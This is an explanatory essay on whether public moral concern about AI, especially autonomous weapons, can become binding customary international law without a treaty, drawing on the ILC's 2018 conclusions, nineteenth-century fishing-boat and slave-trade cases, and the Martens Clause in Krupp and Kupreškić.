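# Can public moral sentiment about AI become binding international law without a treaty?

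## How a rule can bind states without a treaty

Many people and most governments want legal limits on some uses of artificial intelligence. Countries usually set such limits by treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, but treaty talks have gone badly. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) takes that count from the Guardian. The conference could decide only by consensus of its 128 parties. With Russia and the United States opposed, it ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

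States also have duties under customary international law (CIL, or custom), unwritten law that binds them because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. *Addressing the Chronological Paradox of CIL* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, gives the prohibitions of genocide, torture, slavery and piracy as examples. If moral conviction about AI is widespread enough, perhaps it too could become law before states agree on a treaty. That depends on what it takes to form a rule of custom.

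Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between states, lists the sources of law the judges apply: treaties; "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law"; and general principles of law. It also lists court decisions and the writings of leading legal scholars as secondary aids, but it does not mention public opinion.

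### Practice and acceptance as law

Lawyers read two requirements into the phrase "general practice accepted as law". The first is general state practice, which covers what states do, say or deliberately refrain from doing, through any branch of government. The second is *opinio juris*, states' acceptance that the practice is legally required, permitted or forbidden, and not merely wise, polite or moral. Under this two-element test, custom exists only where the evidence establishes each requirement separately.

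A shared practice is something like customary law only if the people who follow it believe they are obliged to. Suppose the residents of a street have for years kept the kerb outside number 4 free of cars. They may do it because they are fond of the old man who lives there, who walks badly, or because they believe he has a right to the space. Counting parked cars would not show which. If a newcomer parks there, neighbours who act from fondness will think the newcomer inconsiderate, while neighbours who believe in the right will tell the newcomer to move the car. The newcomer will then treat the right as real too, by moving the car or claiming to have permission.

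The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), a dispute over how to divide the seabed between West Germany and its neighbors Denmark and the Netherlands. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the equidistance method, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inward, that method would have left West Germany with a small share. A 1958 convention prescribed equidistance in some circumstances, but West Germany was not bound by it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had since become customary international law.

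The judges accepted that a treaty rule can pass into custom and bind outsiders, but they would not lightly find that it had, and they agreed with Germany that equidistance had not. The two governments could point to some fifteen boundaries drawn or planned by equidistance. More than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became so, and were presumably applying it. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought custom obliged them, and there were other good reasons to use the method. Even many more examples would not have been enough, because the acts had to show "a belief that this practice is rendered obligatory" by a rule of law. The judges observed that states follow a good deal of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

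Nineteen years earlier, in the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case*, the evidence of practice was weak as well. Colombia's embassy in Lima had sheltered Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician whom Peru wanted to prosecute. Colombia claimed that, under Latin American custom, the state granting asylum could decide for itself that the alleged offence was political, and that its decision bound Peru. The Court replied that a state relying on such a custom must prove it. Colombia cited treaties that few states had ratified (no more than eleven for one, two for another) and many cases in which governments had granted and respected asylum. The judges found "so much uncertainty and contradiction" in this record, and so much political expediency, that they could not identify a uniform usage accepted as law.

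Colombia's argument ran into difficulty partly because many governments had respected asylum in embassies without showing that they accepted the much narrower rule about who classifies the offence. An argument from general unease about AI to a specific prohibition will face the same difficulty.

### The 2018 conclusions

Lawyers now turn to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) for a fuller account of the test. The Commission is a body of legal experts that works under the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. It took up the subject in 2012 with Michael Wood as special rapporteur (the member who drafts the reports) and revised its text in response to governments' comments, according to its history of the project, *Identification of customary international law*. The United States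 called the result "an impressive draft", as reported in a summary record of the Commission. In December 2018 the General Assembly took note of the sixteen conclusions and annexed them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). Taking note is weaker than endorsing, and the conclusions are not binding. Their authority comes from their reception by states and from how closely they follow the case law.

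The Commission counts both words and actions as practice, including diplomatic notes, conduct at conferences, statutes, court judgments and military operations. No form of practice automatically outranks another. A state's treatment of its own nationals can count. Conduct does not count while other states are unaware of it, so a classified military directive on AI would contribute nothing until other governments learned of it.

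Inaction can also help create custom, but only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain. The judges in the North Sea case took this condition from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. It matters greatly for any proposed ban, because there may be little to observe except states not doing something, and whether this counts depends on why they are not doing it. A government that has no autonomous weapons because it cannot build or afford them has not abstained in this sense.

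The practice must also be general, which the Commission defines as "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". No fixed number of states is required, and not every state has to take part, but the participants should include states that had an opportunity to apply the rule, and they should represent the various interests and regions. Above all, the inquiry must cover specially affected states, meaning those most involved in the activity or most concerned by the alleged rule. For a rule on navigation, these would be the relevant coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. The Commission warns that the term does not refer to a state's power, but for AI it will still include the countries that build the most capable systems, some of which are among the least keen on new rules. It may equally include countries whose people are likely to be subjected to those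 systems. That reading would help those who want a prohibition, but they would still have to take account of what the countries building the systems do.

State practice need not be perfectly consistent. Once a rule exists, a state that breaks it but denies the facts or claims an exception tends to confirm it. There is also no minimum period. In the North Sea case, the convention had been in force for less than five years, but the judges did not think this alone prevented a customary rule from forming. They asked whether practice during that period, including that of specially affected states, had been extensive and virtually uniform. Some time must still pass, and the Commission says there is no such thing as "instant custom".

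Evidence of opinio juris can come from public statements, military manuals, published legal advice, diplomatic correspondence, national judgments or treaty texts. The best evidence is an express public statement that custom requires, permits or forbids the conduct. A statement at the time that no such rule exists can cancel the effect of practice that would otherwise support the rule. A state's silence about what others do counts only if the state knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and was in circumstances that called for a response. The Commission also gives weight to conduct that goes against a state's own clear interests, because acceptance of a legal duty is then a more likely explanation. A government's decision to give up a militarily useful AI system would therefore be better evidence than a decision to renounce one it had never wanted.

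Resolutions of the UN General Assembly are the easiest way for governments to give moral concern about AI an official form. Under conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, however large the majority, but it can be evidence of what states accept as law and can encourage a practice that later becomes custom. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the text is worded as a declaration of existing law or only as encouragement, on how delegates explained their votes, and on who voted against or abstained. Resolutions that attract negative votes or abstentions are unlikely to reflect custom. Because states often vote for political reasons, the Commission repeats the Court's advice to read resolutions "with all due caution". A resolution is not evidence of custom if state practice is absent or contradicts it.

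A rule can form over the protests of a few. Conclusion 15 protects the persistent objector, a state that clearly and continually rejected the rule while it was forming. Such a state escapes the rule for as long as it keeps objecting. The conditions are strict:

- The state must object before the rule has formed; afterwards it is too late.
- It must make its objection unambiguous and known to other states. Words suffice.
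- It must repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up.

The objector bears the burden of proving all this. The Commission leaves open how the doctrine applies to peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart.

If a significant number of states object, there is no general practice accepted as law, so the rule does not form for any state. Some governments try both to prevent a rule and to avoid being bound by it if it forms. When states began to claim a territorial sea of up to twelve miles, some of those that preferred three, four or six hoped to keep the narrower limit as the general rule, and in any case refused to have wider seas enforced against them. A handful of objectors could be enough to stop a rule on AI if they were the specially affected states.

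### Where public feeling enters

All the evidence described so far comes from states or, in certain cases, from international organisations such as the European Union. According to the Commission, the conduct of campaign groups, private individuals, transnational corporations and armed groups is "neither creative nor expressive" of custom. Opinion polls, petitions, open letters from scientists and AI companies' pledges about their own models are therefore neither state practice nor direct evidence of opinio juris. Even official statements of the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose views on the law of war governments take seriously, are not practice as such. Private conduct can stimulate or record the conduct of governments, but it matters "only to the extent that States have endorsed or reacted to" it.

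The other obstacle is motive. According to the Commission, no rule results if states follow a practice solely for reasons outside the law. Its example is the red carpet for a visiting head of state, which no government thinks the law requires. Morality is not among the motives the Commission lists (comity, political expediency and convenience), but a purely moral motive is not enough either, because the state must act with "a sense of legal right or obligation". A government that bans an AI system only because it finds the system repugnant does not meet that requirement. But a government that finds a practice repugnant can still meet it if it also considers the practice unlawful.

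So public sentiment has to pass through governments, and it can lose its effect at each stage. Citizens can press their government to take a position, but it may decline or weigh their feelings against its military's wishes. If it does take a position, it still has to act on it, because belief without any practice behind it is "mere aspiration". If a state calls for a prohibition at the United Nations but buys the system it wants prohibited, its practice is inconsistent, and the Commission would give it less weight.

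If the government does change its conduct, it must also present the change as something international law requires. I suspect this is where a moral campaign is most likely to fail without noticing, because a minister who announces that the conduct will stop as a matter of national policy has given campaigners what they asked for. Such an announcement does little to establish custom, since practice that states feel legally free to abandon does not count. National legislation has the same weakness. It usually reflects political choice, and it becomes good evidence of opinio juris mainly when the legislature or government specifies that custom requires it. Enough other states must then do the same.

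The Commission accepts that an inquiry may begin with a written text that expresses a widespread legal conviction and then look for matching practice. A declaration on AI could therefore come before the conduct it describes, but the conduct would still have to follow.

### Believing in a law that does not yet exist

A new customary rule can form only if states believe that the law already obliges them, but the law does not oblige them until the rule exists. *Addressing the Chronological Paradox of CIL* illustrates this old puzzle with rich countries that donate vaccines to poor ones during a pandemic. If the duty to donate comes only from a customary rule, and the rule comes only from a belief in the duty, it is hard to see how the first states to hold that belief could have been right. The Commission largely avoids the problem because its conclusions concern how to identify rules and do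 not deal systematically with how rules emerge.

The French jurist François Gény answered that the first states to follow a rule mistakenly believe they have a legal duty. When enough states repeat the mistake, the resulting expectations turn into a real duty. This breaks the circle, but it founds a branch of law on error. *Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, describes a minority reading of opinio juris as implicit agreement. On this reading, states need not believe that a rule already exists, because their consent creates it. Consent explains well why a persistent objector is not bound, but it explains less well why states that never considered the question are.

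The 2024 chapter considers two solutions. In the first, collective belief creates the obligation, just as two communities can make a river a frontier by treating it as one. The difficulty is explaining why the obligation is legal before any legal rule imposes it. The second relies on good faith, which is already a general principle of law. If a group of states behaves in a certain way for long enough that others come to rely on it, good faith obliges the group to continue, and its repeated conduct grows into a custom that binds everyone. On this account, the early believers are right that they have a duty. The weak point is the step from reliance to obligation, since the International Court of Justice has declined to infer a general rule on legitimate expectations from arbitral awards in investment disputes.

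Moral conviction has its best chance of contributing to binding law under an account based on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. According to *Solving The Chronological Paradox In Customary International Law*, states need only come to believe that there is a standard they ought to follow. The standard becomes law through a separate, shared "rule of recognition," by which the officials of the international system treat custom as a source of valid law. The belief and the rule are easy to confuse because the same states hold the belief and apply the rule. *Customary International Law* goes further in the same direction by explaining opinio juris in terms of moral judgment.

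If either account is right, a rule could begin with a shared belief that some use of AI is wrong. A court would still want the evidence that the judges asked for in 1969. Governments can produce it when one claims that the law is already on its side and others accept the claim, protest or stay silent. A government that wanted to start a rule on AI this way would have to call the conduct unlawful when most lawyers would say it was lawful, and then keep to the rule itself.

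## How courts treated moral feeling about fishing boats and the slave trade

Judges had to separate moral feeling from law long before the two-element test took its modern form. In the nineteenth century they did so in cases about enemy fishermen in wartime and the Atlantic slave trade. Humane feeling clearly favored one side on both subjects. The fishermen won their case. Judges disagreed about the slave trade, but the prevailing view was that international law still allowed it.

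### Fishing boats as prize of war

On 25 April 1898, in the first days of the Spanish-American War, an American gunboat captured the Paquete Habana, a 43-foot sloop returning to Havana with a crew of three and a cargo of live fish. Two days later another American ship took the Lola, a schooner with a crew of six. The fishermen carried no weapons and had not heard of the war until American warships stopped them. But Spanish subjects owned both boats, and under the law of prize a state at war could generally seize enemy merchant property at sea. A federal court in Florida condemned the boats because no ordinance, treaty or proclamation exempted them, and they sold at auction for $490 and $800.

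In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Paquete Habana* (1900), six of the nine justices held the capture of two fishing boats unlawful. Justice Horace Gray argued that sparing coastal fishing boats was "an ancient usage among civilized nations" that had gradually become a rule of international law. He traced the precedents back to 1403, when Henry IV of England let French fishermen work the herring season under a treaty with the French king. In 1521 the Emperor Charles V and Francis I of France, though at war, agreed to leave each other's herring boats alone until the end of the following January, because the poor depended on the catch. Louis XVI of France ordered his ships in 1779 not to disturb English fishermen. The United States promised in a 1785 treaty with Prussia to leave fishermen alone if the two countries fought, and its navy let Mexican boats fish during the war of 1846. France gave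 similar orders in three wars between 1854 and 1870, and Japan exempted coastal fishing boats when it went to war with China in 1894.

Countries did not always spare enemy fishing boats. France stopped doing so late in the seventeenth century, by one account because its enemies kept carrying off French fishermen while their own fished in safety. In January 1798 Britain ordered its captains to seize French and Dutch fishing boats. It withdrew the order in 1800, restored it in January 1801 and withdrew it again that March. When ministers withdrew it for the last time, they insisted that the freedom to fish rested on "a simple concession" and would always depend on the convenience of the moment.

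Britain's leading admiralty judge, Sir William Scott (later Lord Stowell), had taken much the same view in 1798 when he condemned a small Dutch fishing vessel. He said that states had usually spared such boats in earlier wars, but that this was "a rule of comity only, and not of legal decision", comity being courtesy between states. Gray answered that Scott was applying the government's order of that year and had strong evidence of fraud before him. He also held that the century since then was long enough for what began as "custom or comity, courtesy or concession" to grow into settled law by general assent.

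To prove that assent, Gray used treaties, royal orders, naval records, prize-court rulings and, at greatest length, legal writers from France, Germany, Argentina, the Netherlands, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Italy. He used the writers as evidence of what the law was, not for their "speculations" about what it ought to be. The Spanish author was an especially good witness because a royal order had made his book a text in Spain's naval schools. Other writers gave Gray less support. The French writer Ortolan thought the custom was not general enough to make an absolute rule, and the English writer Hall observed that no state seemed to have granted the immunity when doing so was inconvenient. Gray's best evidence was that, after British orders of 1806 and 1810 protected boats bringing fresh fish to market, he could find no instance of any nation denying the exemption to private coastal boats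 that were honestly fishing.

He based the rule on humanity to poor and industrious men and on "the mutual convenience of belligerent States". It was a narrow rule that gave way to military necessity and did not protect boats that helped the enemy, or ships that hunted whales or seals, or that salted cod for sale. American courts would turn to custom only where they found no treaty, no controlling act of the President or Congress, and no controlling earlier judicial decision. The Court ordered the government to repay the sale proceeds with compensatory damages.

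Chief Justice Melville Fuller, joined by Justices Harlan and McKenna, denied that any such rule existed. He called the exemption "essentially an act of grace, and not a matter of right", which a government could extend or refuse as it judged the emergency required. He took the argument from an earlier Chief Justice, John Marshall, who had described usage toward enemy property as "a guide which the sovereign follows or abandons at his will". On this view, a ruler who abandoned the usage would deserve reproach but would break no rule that a court could enforce.

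Fuller also disputed the evidence. In the Crimean War, allied squadrons had swept the Sea of Azov of all craft that could carry supplies. In 1846, one American commodore spared fishing boats on Mexico's east coast, but another ordered the capture of every Mexican vessel on the west coast. The treaties with Prussia and Mexico protected fishermen living in unfortified places but did not mention their boats. In 1895 and again in 1898, the US Navy published lectures by Freeman Snow, who taught that the exemption was not a rule of international law. Above all, Fuller found it hard to conceive of a universal law of the sea that Great Britain had not accepted. He also thought the two boats fell outside the supposed rule, because they had tanks for live fish, made long voyages and were in substance commercial ventures.

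By present-day standards Fuller's point about legal belief is hard to dismiss. Louis XVI attributed his order to "the sentiments of humanity" and hoped his enemies would copy it, while the British ministers of 1801 expressly denied any duty. France made the clearest official statements that the law required restraint. In 1801 Napoleon Bonaparte protested that the British seizures violated the common law of civilized nations, and a French prize court restored a Portuguese fishing boat on grounds of humanity and international law. For other countries, Gray inferred legal belief mostly from long, consistent conduct and their jurists' writings. In 1969 the International Court of Justice refused to draw that inference from some fifteen seabed boundaries, but it had only a few years of practice to consider.

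### Abhorrence of the slave trade

Moral feeling against the slave trade was far stronger than moral feeling for sparing fishing boats, but it had much less state practice behind it. *Le Louis*, a High Court of Admiralty case, began in March 1816, when a British cutter off West Africa captured a French ship on a slaving voyage. The French crew resisted, and eight British sailors and three Frenchmen died. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to London, where Scott heard the case. The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the trade, as its 1815 treaty with Britain implied, and that the voyage violated the law of nations.

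*The 'melancholy transaction'*, an account of the case by the historical research project Securing Europe, describes Scott as an avowed abolitionist. He nevertheless said he must judge the trade "not according to any private moral apprehensions of my own". In a passage that Marshall later quoted, Scott held that a court must look to "the legal standard of morality", which he found in the general and ancient practice of states, their treaties and their laws. By that standard, slave trading was not a crime against the law of nations. It was not piracy either, because slavers did not attack ships of every country indiscriminately. In peacetime, a navy could search foreign ships only if they were pirates or a treaty allowed it. Scott also found no proof that France had banned the trade at the time, and he ordered the ship restored.

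Five years later, Justice Joseph Story reached the opposite conclusion about the law in *United States v. The La Jeune Eugenie* (1822), in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts. The US Navy had seized a French-flagged schooner off West Africa that had a false deck and carried handcuffs and unusually large stores of water. Story derived the law of nations first from "the general principles of right and justice", then from custom where a matter was indifferent or questionable, and lastly from treaties. In his view, any doctrine that followed by correct reasoning from moral obligation was already part of the law, unless states had relaxed it by their general practice. On this method, moral conviction needs no supporting practice to become law. Practice matters only as a possible exception, which states lose once they publicly renounce the practice.

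Story thought that the nations had renounced the slave trade. European governments had condemned it at conferences in Vienna, Aix-la-Chapelle and London, and France had told Britain that the French trade would cease "everywhere and forever". Britain punished slave trading as a felony, and an American statute of 1820 made it piracy, punishable by death. Story also relied on an earlier British appeal judgment, in which the court presumed that the trade was illegal unless a slave trader proved that his own country's law permitted it.

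But Story made an exception for slave trading that a foreign government protected, reasoning that no nation was the guardian of the whole world's morals. This conceded much of what Scott had insisted on, because Story's principle then applied fully only to traders whose own governments did not protect them. French law by then forbade slave voyages to French colonies, and Story said that this alone would incline him to reject the owners' claim. He handed the schooner to the French consul so that France could deal with it.

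William Sullivan, the owners' lawyer, made an objection that a government could now raise against a declaration on AI. He called the slave trade a "sin of deepest dye" and denied that he was defending it. But he said Europe's sovereigns had merely "happened to meet, and to converse, upon a great moral evil" and promised to restrain their own subjects when circumstances allowed. He asked how that had changed the law for the United States, which had taken no part. France and the United States had both refused to let foreign navies search their ships for slaves. Sullivan argued that if nations wanted a universal crime, they should agree on one and set penalties for it, not leave a judge to presume their consent.

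The US Supreme Court settled the question for American courts in 1825, in the Antelope case (judgment on Justia). A privateer with a largely American crew had captured the Antelope, a Spanish slave ship, off Africa and put on board people taken from other slave ships. An American revenue cutter brought it into Savannah with more than 280 Africans on board. The consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed them as property, and the United States argued for their freedom. Francis Scott Key, for the government, told the justices that "by the law of nature, all men are free". Four of the six justices who heard the case owned slaves, according to Salon (2015).

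Marshall accepted most of the moral argument. He agreed that the trade was contrary to the law of nature, described how abolitionists had roused public opinion in Britain, and was not surprised "that public feeling should march somewhat in advance of strict law". But he judged the law of nations by general usage, and Europe and America had carried on the trade without opposition for nearly two centuries. He wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights", so no nation could impose its own abolition on another. A right that all nations held by common consent could end only by consent, so the trade stayed lawful for nations that had not given it up.

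Marshall's test is stricter than the modern law of custom, under which a new rule can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. He also considered a narrow range of states. He held that a jurist should look to the usage of his own part of the world, and he treated Africa mainly as a place where captors still enslaved prisoners of war. Redwood (2024), in *A Brutal Anomaly*, objects that histories built on treaties leave out non-Western societies. Redwood argues that British and French chattel slavery was illegal even while it flourished, because the owners' unlimited rights over people violated general principles of law. Those principles are a separate source of law from custom, and relying on them is closer to Story's method.

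The justices split equally on whether to return any of the Africans to the claimants, so the lower court's order stood on that point, but they required specific proof of ownership. Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism* records that some of the Africans eventually went free and others went into slavery.

### How states built the ban

Abolitionists had already won a British law that barred the country's subjects from the trade in 1807 and an American ban on importing slaves that took effect in 1808. Neither law could bind foreigners, so Britain needed other governments' consent. *Securing Europe* credits Scott's ruling with turning British diplomacy away from a universal claim of piracy and toward bilateral treaties on searching and seizing slave ships. However, Britain had signed the first of these treaties, with Portugal and Spain, a few months before he ruled. Helfman (2006),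 in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, argues that the British court there had pushed the slaving powers to negotiate by condemning their ships. If so, seizures that were unlawful under Scott's reasoning helped produce the treaties that authorized later seizures.

The treaties set up international courts to decide the fate of captured ships. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes those in Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro. Over several decades the courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. The United States stayed out until 1862. According to Martinez (2011), American objectors opposed letting foreign judges try Americans for breaches of American law, but not for breaches of international law. They believed, however, that the general law of nations still allowed the trade. An Anglo-American convention of 1824, described in the United States Reports,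 therefore called slave trading piracy "under the laws of both countries", but it never came into force.

General treaties followed much later. States agreed on measures against the trade at Brussels in 1890 and undertook to suppress it in the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926. *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (2023) continues the legal history with a supplementary convention adopted in 1956 and then the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which makes enslavement a crime against humanity. According to *Slavery, Legal Aspects of*, the change from accepted practice to international crime took about a century and a half.

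Each treaty bound only its parties, but the treaties and national laws together removed the facts on which Scott and Marshall had relied. Once governments had stopped authorizing the trade and no longer claimed a right to it, general usage was against it. In 1970 the International Court of Justice, in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment, named protection from slavery among the duties that every state owes to the international community as a whole. A state owes that duty even if it has not joined the treaties.

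### Why the fishermen won sooner

When Gray wrote, states had been sparing fishing boats on and off for almost five centuries, and he could find no breach in the previous ninety years. Marshall, by contrast, was writing less than twenty years after Britain and the United States banned the slave trade, and slave traders could cite nearly two centuries of official approval.

States also gave up much less by sparing fishing boats than by banning the slave trade. A navy lost very little by leaving a $490 sloop alone, and every maritime country had its own fishermen to protect. The slave trade supplied labor to profitable colonies. Ending it also meant letting British warships stop other countries' ships in peacetime, which France and the United States resisted even while they condemned the trade. Support from Britain, the strongest naval power, was not enough to make the ban law. A proposed limit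 on AI that requires leading states to give up a real advantage or admit foreign inspectors will meet the same kind of resistance.

The courts also differed in how readily they inferred legal belief. Gray inferred it from states' quiet conduct and from textbooks, while Marshall would not infer it even from most of Europe's solemn public condemnation of the slave trade. The reason may partly be whom each court would have to enforce the rule against. Gray was restraining his own country's navy, so humanity and respect for other states led to the same result. Scott and Marshall could have held the slave trade illegal only by letting one state's warships and courts enforce the ban against another state's subjects.

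## The Martens Clause and the public conscience in court

In Scott and Marshall's view, a judge might share humane feeling but could not enforce it. In 1899 governments included a sentence on humanity and the public conscience in a treaty on land warfare. Lawyers still disagree about whether that sentence, known as the Martens Clause, gave moral conviction any legal force.

### A quarrel over occupied territory

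Delegates drafting rules for war on land at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 deadlocked over civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom the occupier could execute, while smaller states wanted to recognize them as lawful combatants. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, describes how the Russian delegate Martens, a law professor, then read out a declaration. The conference adopted it and included a version in the preamble to the convention.

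Martens acknowledged in his text that the new code was incomplete. Until states agreed on a fuller one, "the principles of international law" would still protect civilians and fighters in cases the code did not cover. Those principles result from "the usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". The status of armed civilians remained unresolved, but a Belgian delegate who had objected to some of the draft rules now felt able to vote for them.

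Later drafters kept the wording with small changes. It is in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1907 and in the withdrawal articles of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, so a state that leaves a Geneva convention still has to respect these principles. Meron (2000), in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*, also finds it in a 1968 resolution of a UN human rights conference and in American, British and German military manuals. In 1977 states adopted Additional Protocol I, which extended the protection of civilians in international wars. The 1973 draft had the clause in its preamble, and the negotiators moved it into the treaty's body as Article 1(2). The modern text refers to "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

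### What the clause might mean

Ticehurst found no accepted interpretation of the Martens Clause. The most cautious reading is that the clause only reminds states that custom still binds them where a treaty has gaps. The British government defended this view in the nuclear weapons case that the International Court of Justice decided in 1996. It accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it, but argued that anyone who calls the weapon unlawful must find the prohibition in custom. The United States reads the clause in much the same way, according to a report that Meron cites. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued that "the public conscience" is too vague a concept to support a separate rule. His is the best argument for the cautious reading, because if conscience alone could make law, each side in a war would claim to speak for it, and no army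 could know its duties in advance.

Russia went further and told the Court that the codes of 1949 and 1977 had made the clause redundant. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* also raises this possibility, since Martens offered his text as a stopgap until states had a more complete code. But governments repeated the clause in both codes and gave it a more prominent place in 1977.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented in the 1996 case, pointed out that the Court itself regarded the clause as a rule of customary law. A rule has to require something of states, and he could not see what the clause required if it was only a reminder of other rules. Even as a reminder, the clause stops a government from arguing that whatever a treaty leaves out is allowed. The German military manual of 1992 cites it for this purpose.

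Judges can also use the clause to interpret rules that states have already accepted. The Yugoslavia tribunal did this in one part of its Kupreškić judgment. Two articles of Additional Protocol I require armies to take care to spare civilians but leave much to the attacker's discretion. The judges held that where a rule of humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought) is not strict or precise enough, courts must define its scope by reference to humanity and the public conscience. They therefore read the attacker's discretion as narrowly as possible. For example, they said that a series of attacks on military targets that harm civilians might together break the law, even if each attack alone is of doubtful legality but not plainly unlawful. An advantage of this reading is that it binds no state to a duty it never accepted. But it needs an existing rule, so it cannot create a ban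 where states have accepted none.

The reading of the clause most useful to a moral campaign treats humanity and the public conscience as sources of duties in their own right. Shahabuddeen, the Pacific state of Nauru and Ticehurst all defended versions of it. The clause derives the principles it protects from custom, humanity and the public conscience, and the last two would be superfluous if only custom counted. Shahabuddeen also argued that the Belgian delegate's change of vote made sense only if the clause gave the protection that the disputed articles lacked. Ticehurst argued that the strongest military states can refuse to join a treaty and can block a customary rule by objecting to it, so other states need another way to restrain them. In Ticehurst's view, the clause provides one by linking law made by consent to natural law, which binds states whether they consent or not. Story reasoned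 similarly about the slave trade, but had no treaty text to cite. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* uses the clause to turn the Vatican's moral objection to killing by machines into a legal one.

A court that adopted this reading would have to decide whose conscience to consult. Ticehurst claims that the public conscience gives natural law the objective test it had always lacked, but those who relied on it disagreed about what counts as evidence of it. Nauru cited draft rules and declarations by lawyers and institutions with no connection to governments. Shahabuddeen accepted only authoritative sources, in particular resolutions of the UN General Assembly. If Shahabuddeen is right, governments express the public conscience when they vote, and a resolution could prove conscience even if the vote was too divided to prove custom. States that voted against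 the resolution could then be bound by it. Under Nauru's approach, private associations of lawyers could make law for states.

### The Krupp judgment

Courts have seldom had to choose between these readings. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg ruled on charges that Alfried Krupp and eleven other men from his steel and arms firm had plundered industry in occupied countries and used forced labor. The judges called the preamble to the Hague Convention "much more than a pious declaration". They said humanity and the public conscience were part of a legal standard for cases that the convention's specific rules did not cover.

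Supporters of the wider readings often quote this passage, but it had little effect on the outcome. The Hague rules already required an occupying power to respect private property, and the judges relied on those articles to find the firm's seizures unlawful. Krupp shows that a court was willing to treat the clause as law, but the court did not convict anyone on the basis of the clause alone.

### Reprisals against civilians in Kupreškić

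On 16 April 1993, Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia, killing many of its Muslim inhabitants and driving out others. The village had no Muslim forces or military targets. Six men later stood trial before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council had created in 1993. Defense lawyers pointed to Muslim attacks on Croat villages. The judges rejected the argument that one side's crimes excuse the other's, then considered whether the attack could have been a lawful reprisal, an act that would normally violate the laws of war but that one side commits to make the other stop its own violations.

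The judgment, ICTY (2000), starts from the settled rule that custom forbids reprisals against civilians in the enemy's hands. It was less clear whether custom also protected civilians in the combat zone. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against them too, but the United States, France, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Pakistan and Turkey had not ratified it, so the ban could bind those countries only if it had become custom.

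The judges admitted that state practice did not seem to consistently support such a custom, which would have ended the inquiry under the ordinary test. But they held that, because of the Martens Clause, opinio juris could play "a much greater role" than practice in humanitarian law. Under pressure from the demands of humanity or the public conscience, principles of humanitarian law could become custom "even where State practice is scant or inconsistent". The judges thought this was clear from how states and courts had implemented the clause, but they gave no examples.

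They then explained why humanity condemned reprisals. Reprisals usually strike people who had no part in the original crime, because those responsible are unknown or out of reach. Killing people chosen more or less at random, without trial, violates the most basic human rights. In the past, reprisals may have been practically the only way to make an enemy obey the law, but national and international courts could now punish war criminals.

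The judges still wanted evidence that states shared this view. The American army manual of 1956 implied that reprisals could target only enemy troops, and a Dutch soldiers' handbook of 1974 prohibited reprisals against civilians. British and Austrian manuals of the same period did not go as far. The General Assembly had declared in 1970, by a vast majority, that civilians should not be the object of reprisals, and many states had ratified the Protocol. Over the previous fifty years, countries at war had also usually not claimed a right to such reprisals in the combat area. The judges found that only Iraq had claimed this right in an actual war, against Iran in the 1980s, while France and Britain had raised it only as a hypothetical possibility. They concluded that a customary ban existed and bound even the few states that had wanted to keep the option open.

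The outcome of the case did not depend on the reasoning about custom. Both Croatia and Bosnia had joined Additional Protocol I by 1993, so its ban on reprisals applied to the attack anyway, as the judges acknowledged. In 2001 the tribunal's appeal judges overturned the convictions of the three defendants named Kupreškić because of weaknesses in the evidence, and did not need to decide whether that reasoning was correct.

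### Objections to the reasoning

Some of the world's main military powers opposed the ban. France voted against the Protocol's article on reprisals in 1977 as "contrary to existing international law". Britain entered a reservation on reprisals when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. The head of the American delegation wrote in 1978 that it was unreasonable to expect a nation to absorb massive and continuing attacks on its civilians without responding in kind. The judges recorded all three positions in footnotes.

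*From treaty to custom* (Mantilla 2024) uses archives to show that American opposition went further. In the mid-1980s the United States privately urged Britain, France and West Germany to endorse a declaration of selected principles from the Protocol. The declaration left out the ban on reprisals against civilians and was meant partly to influence which parts of the Protocol might become custom. The allies did not endorse it, but American officials made its contents public at a workshop in 1987. It is hard to call this a mere absence of practice, since one of the states most concerned was trying to prevent the rule from forming. The judges did not ask whether the United States qualified as a persistent objector.

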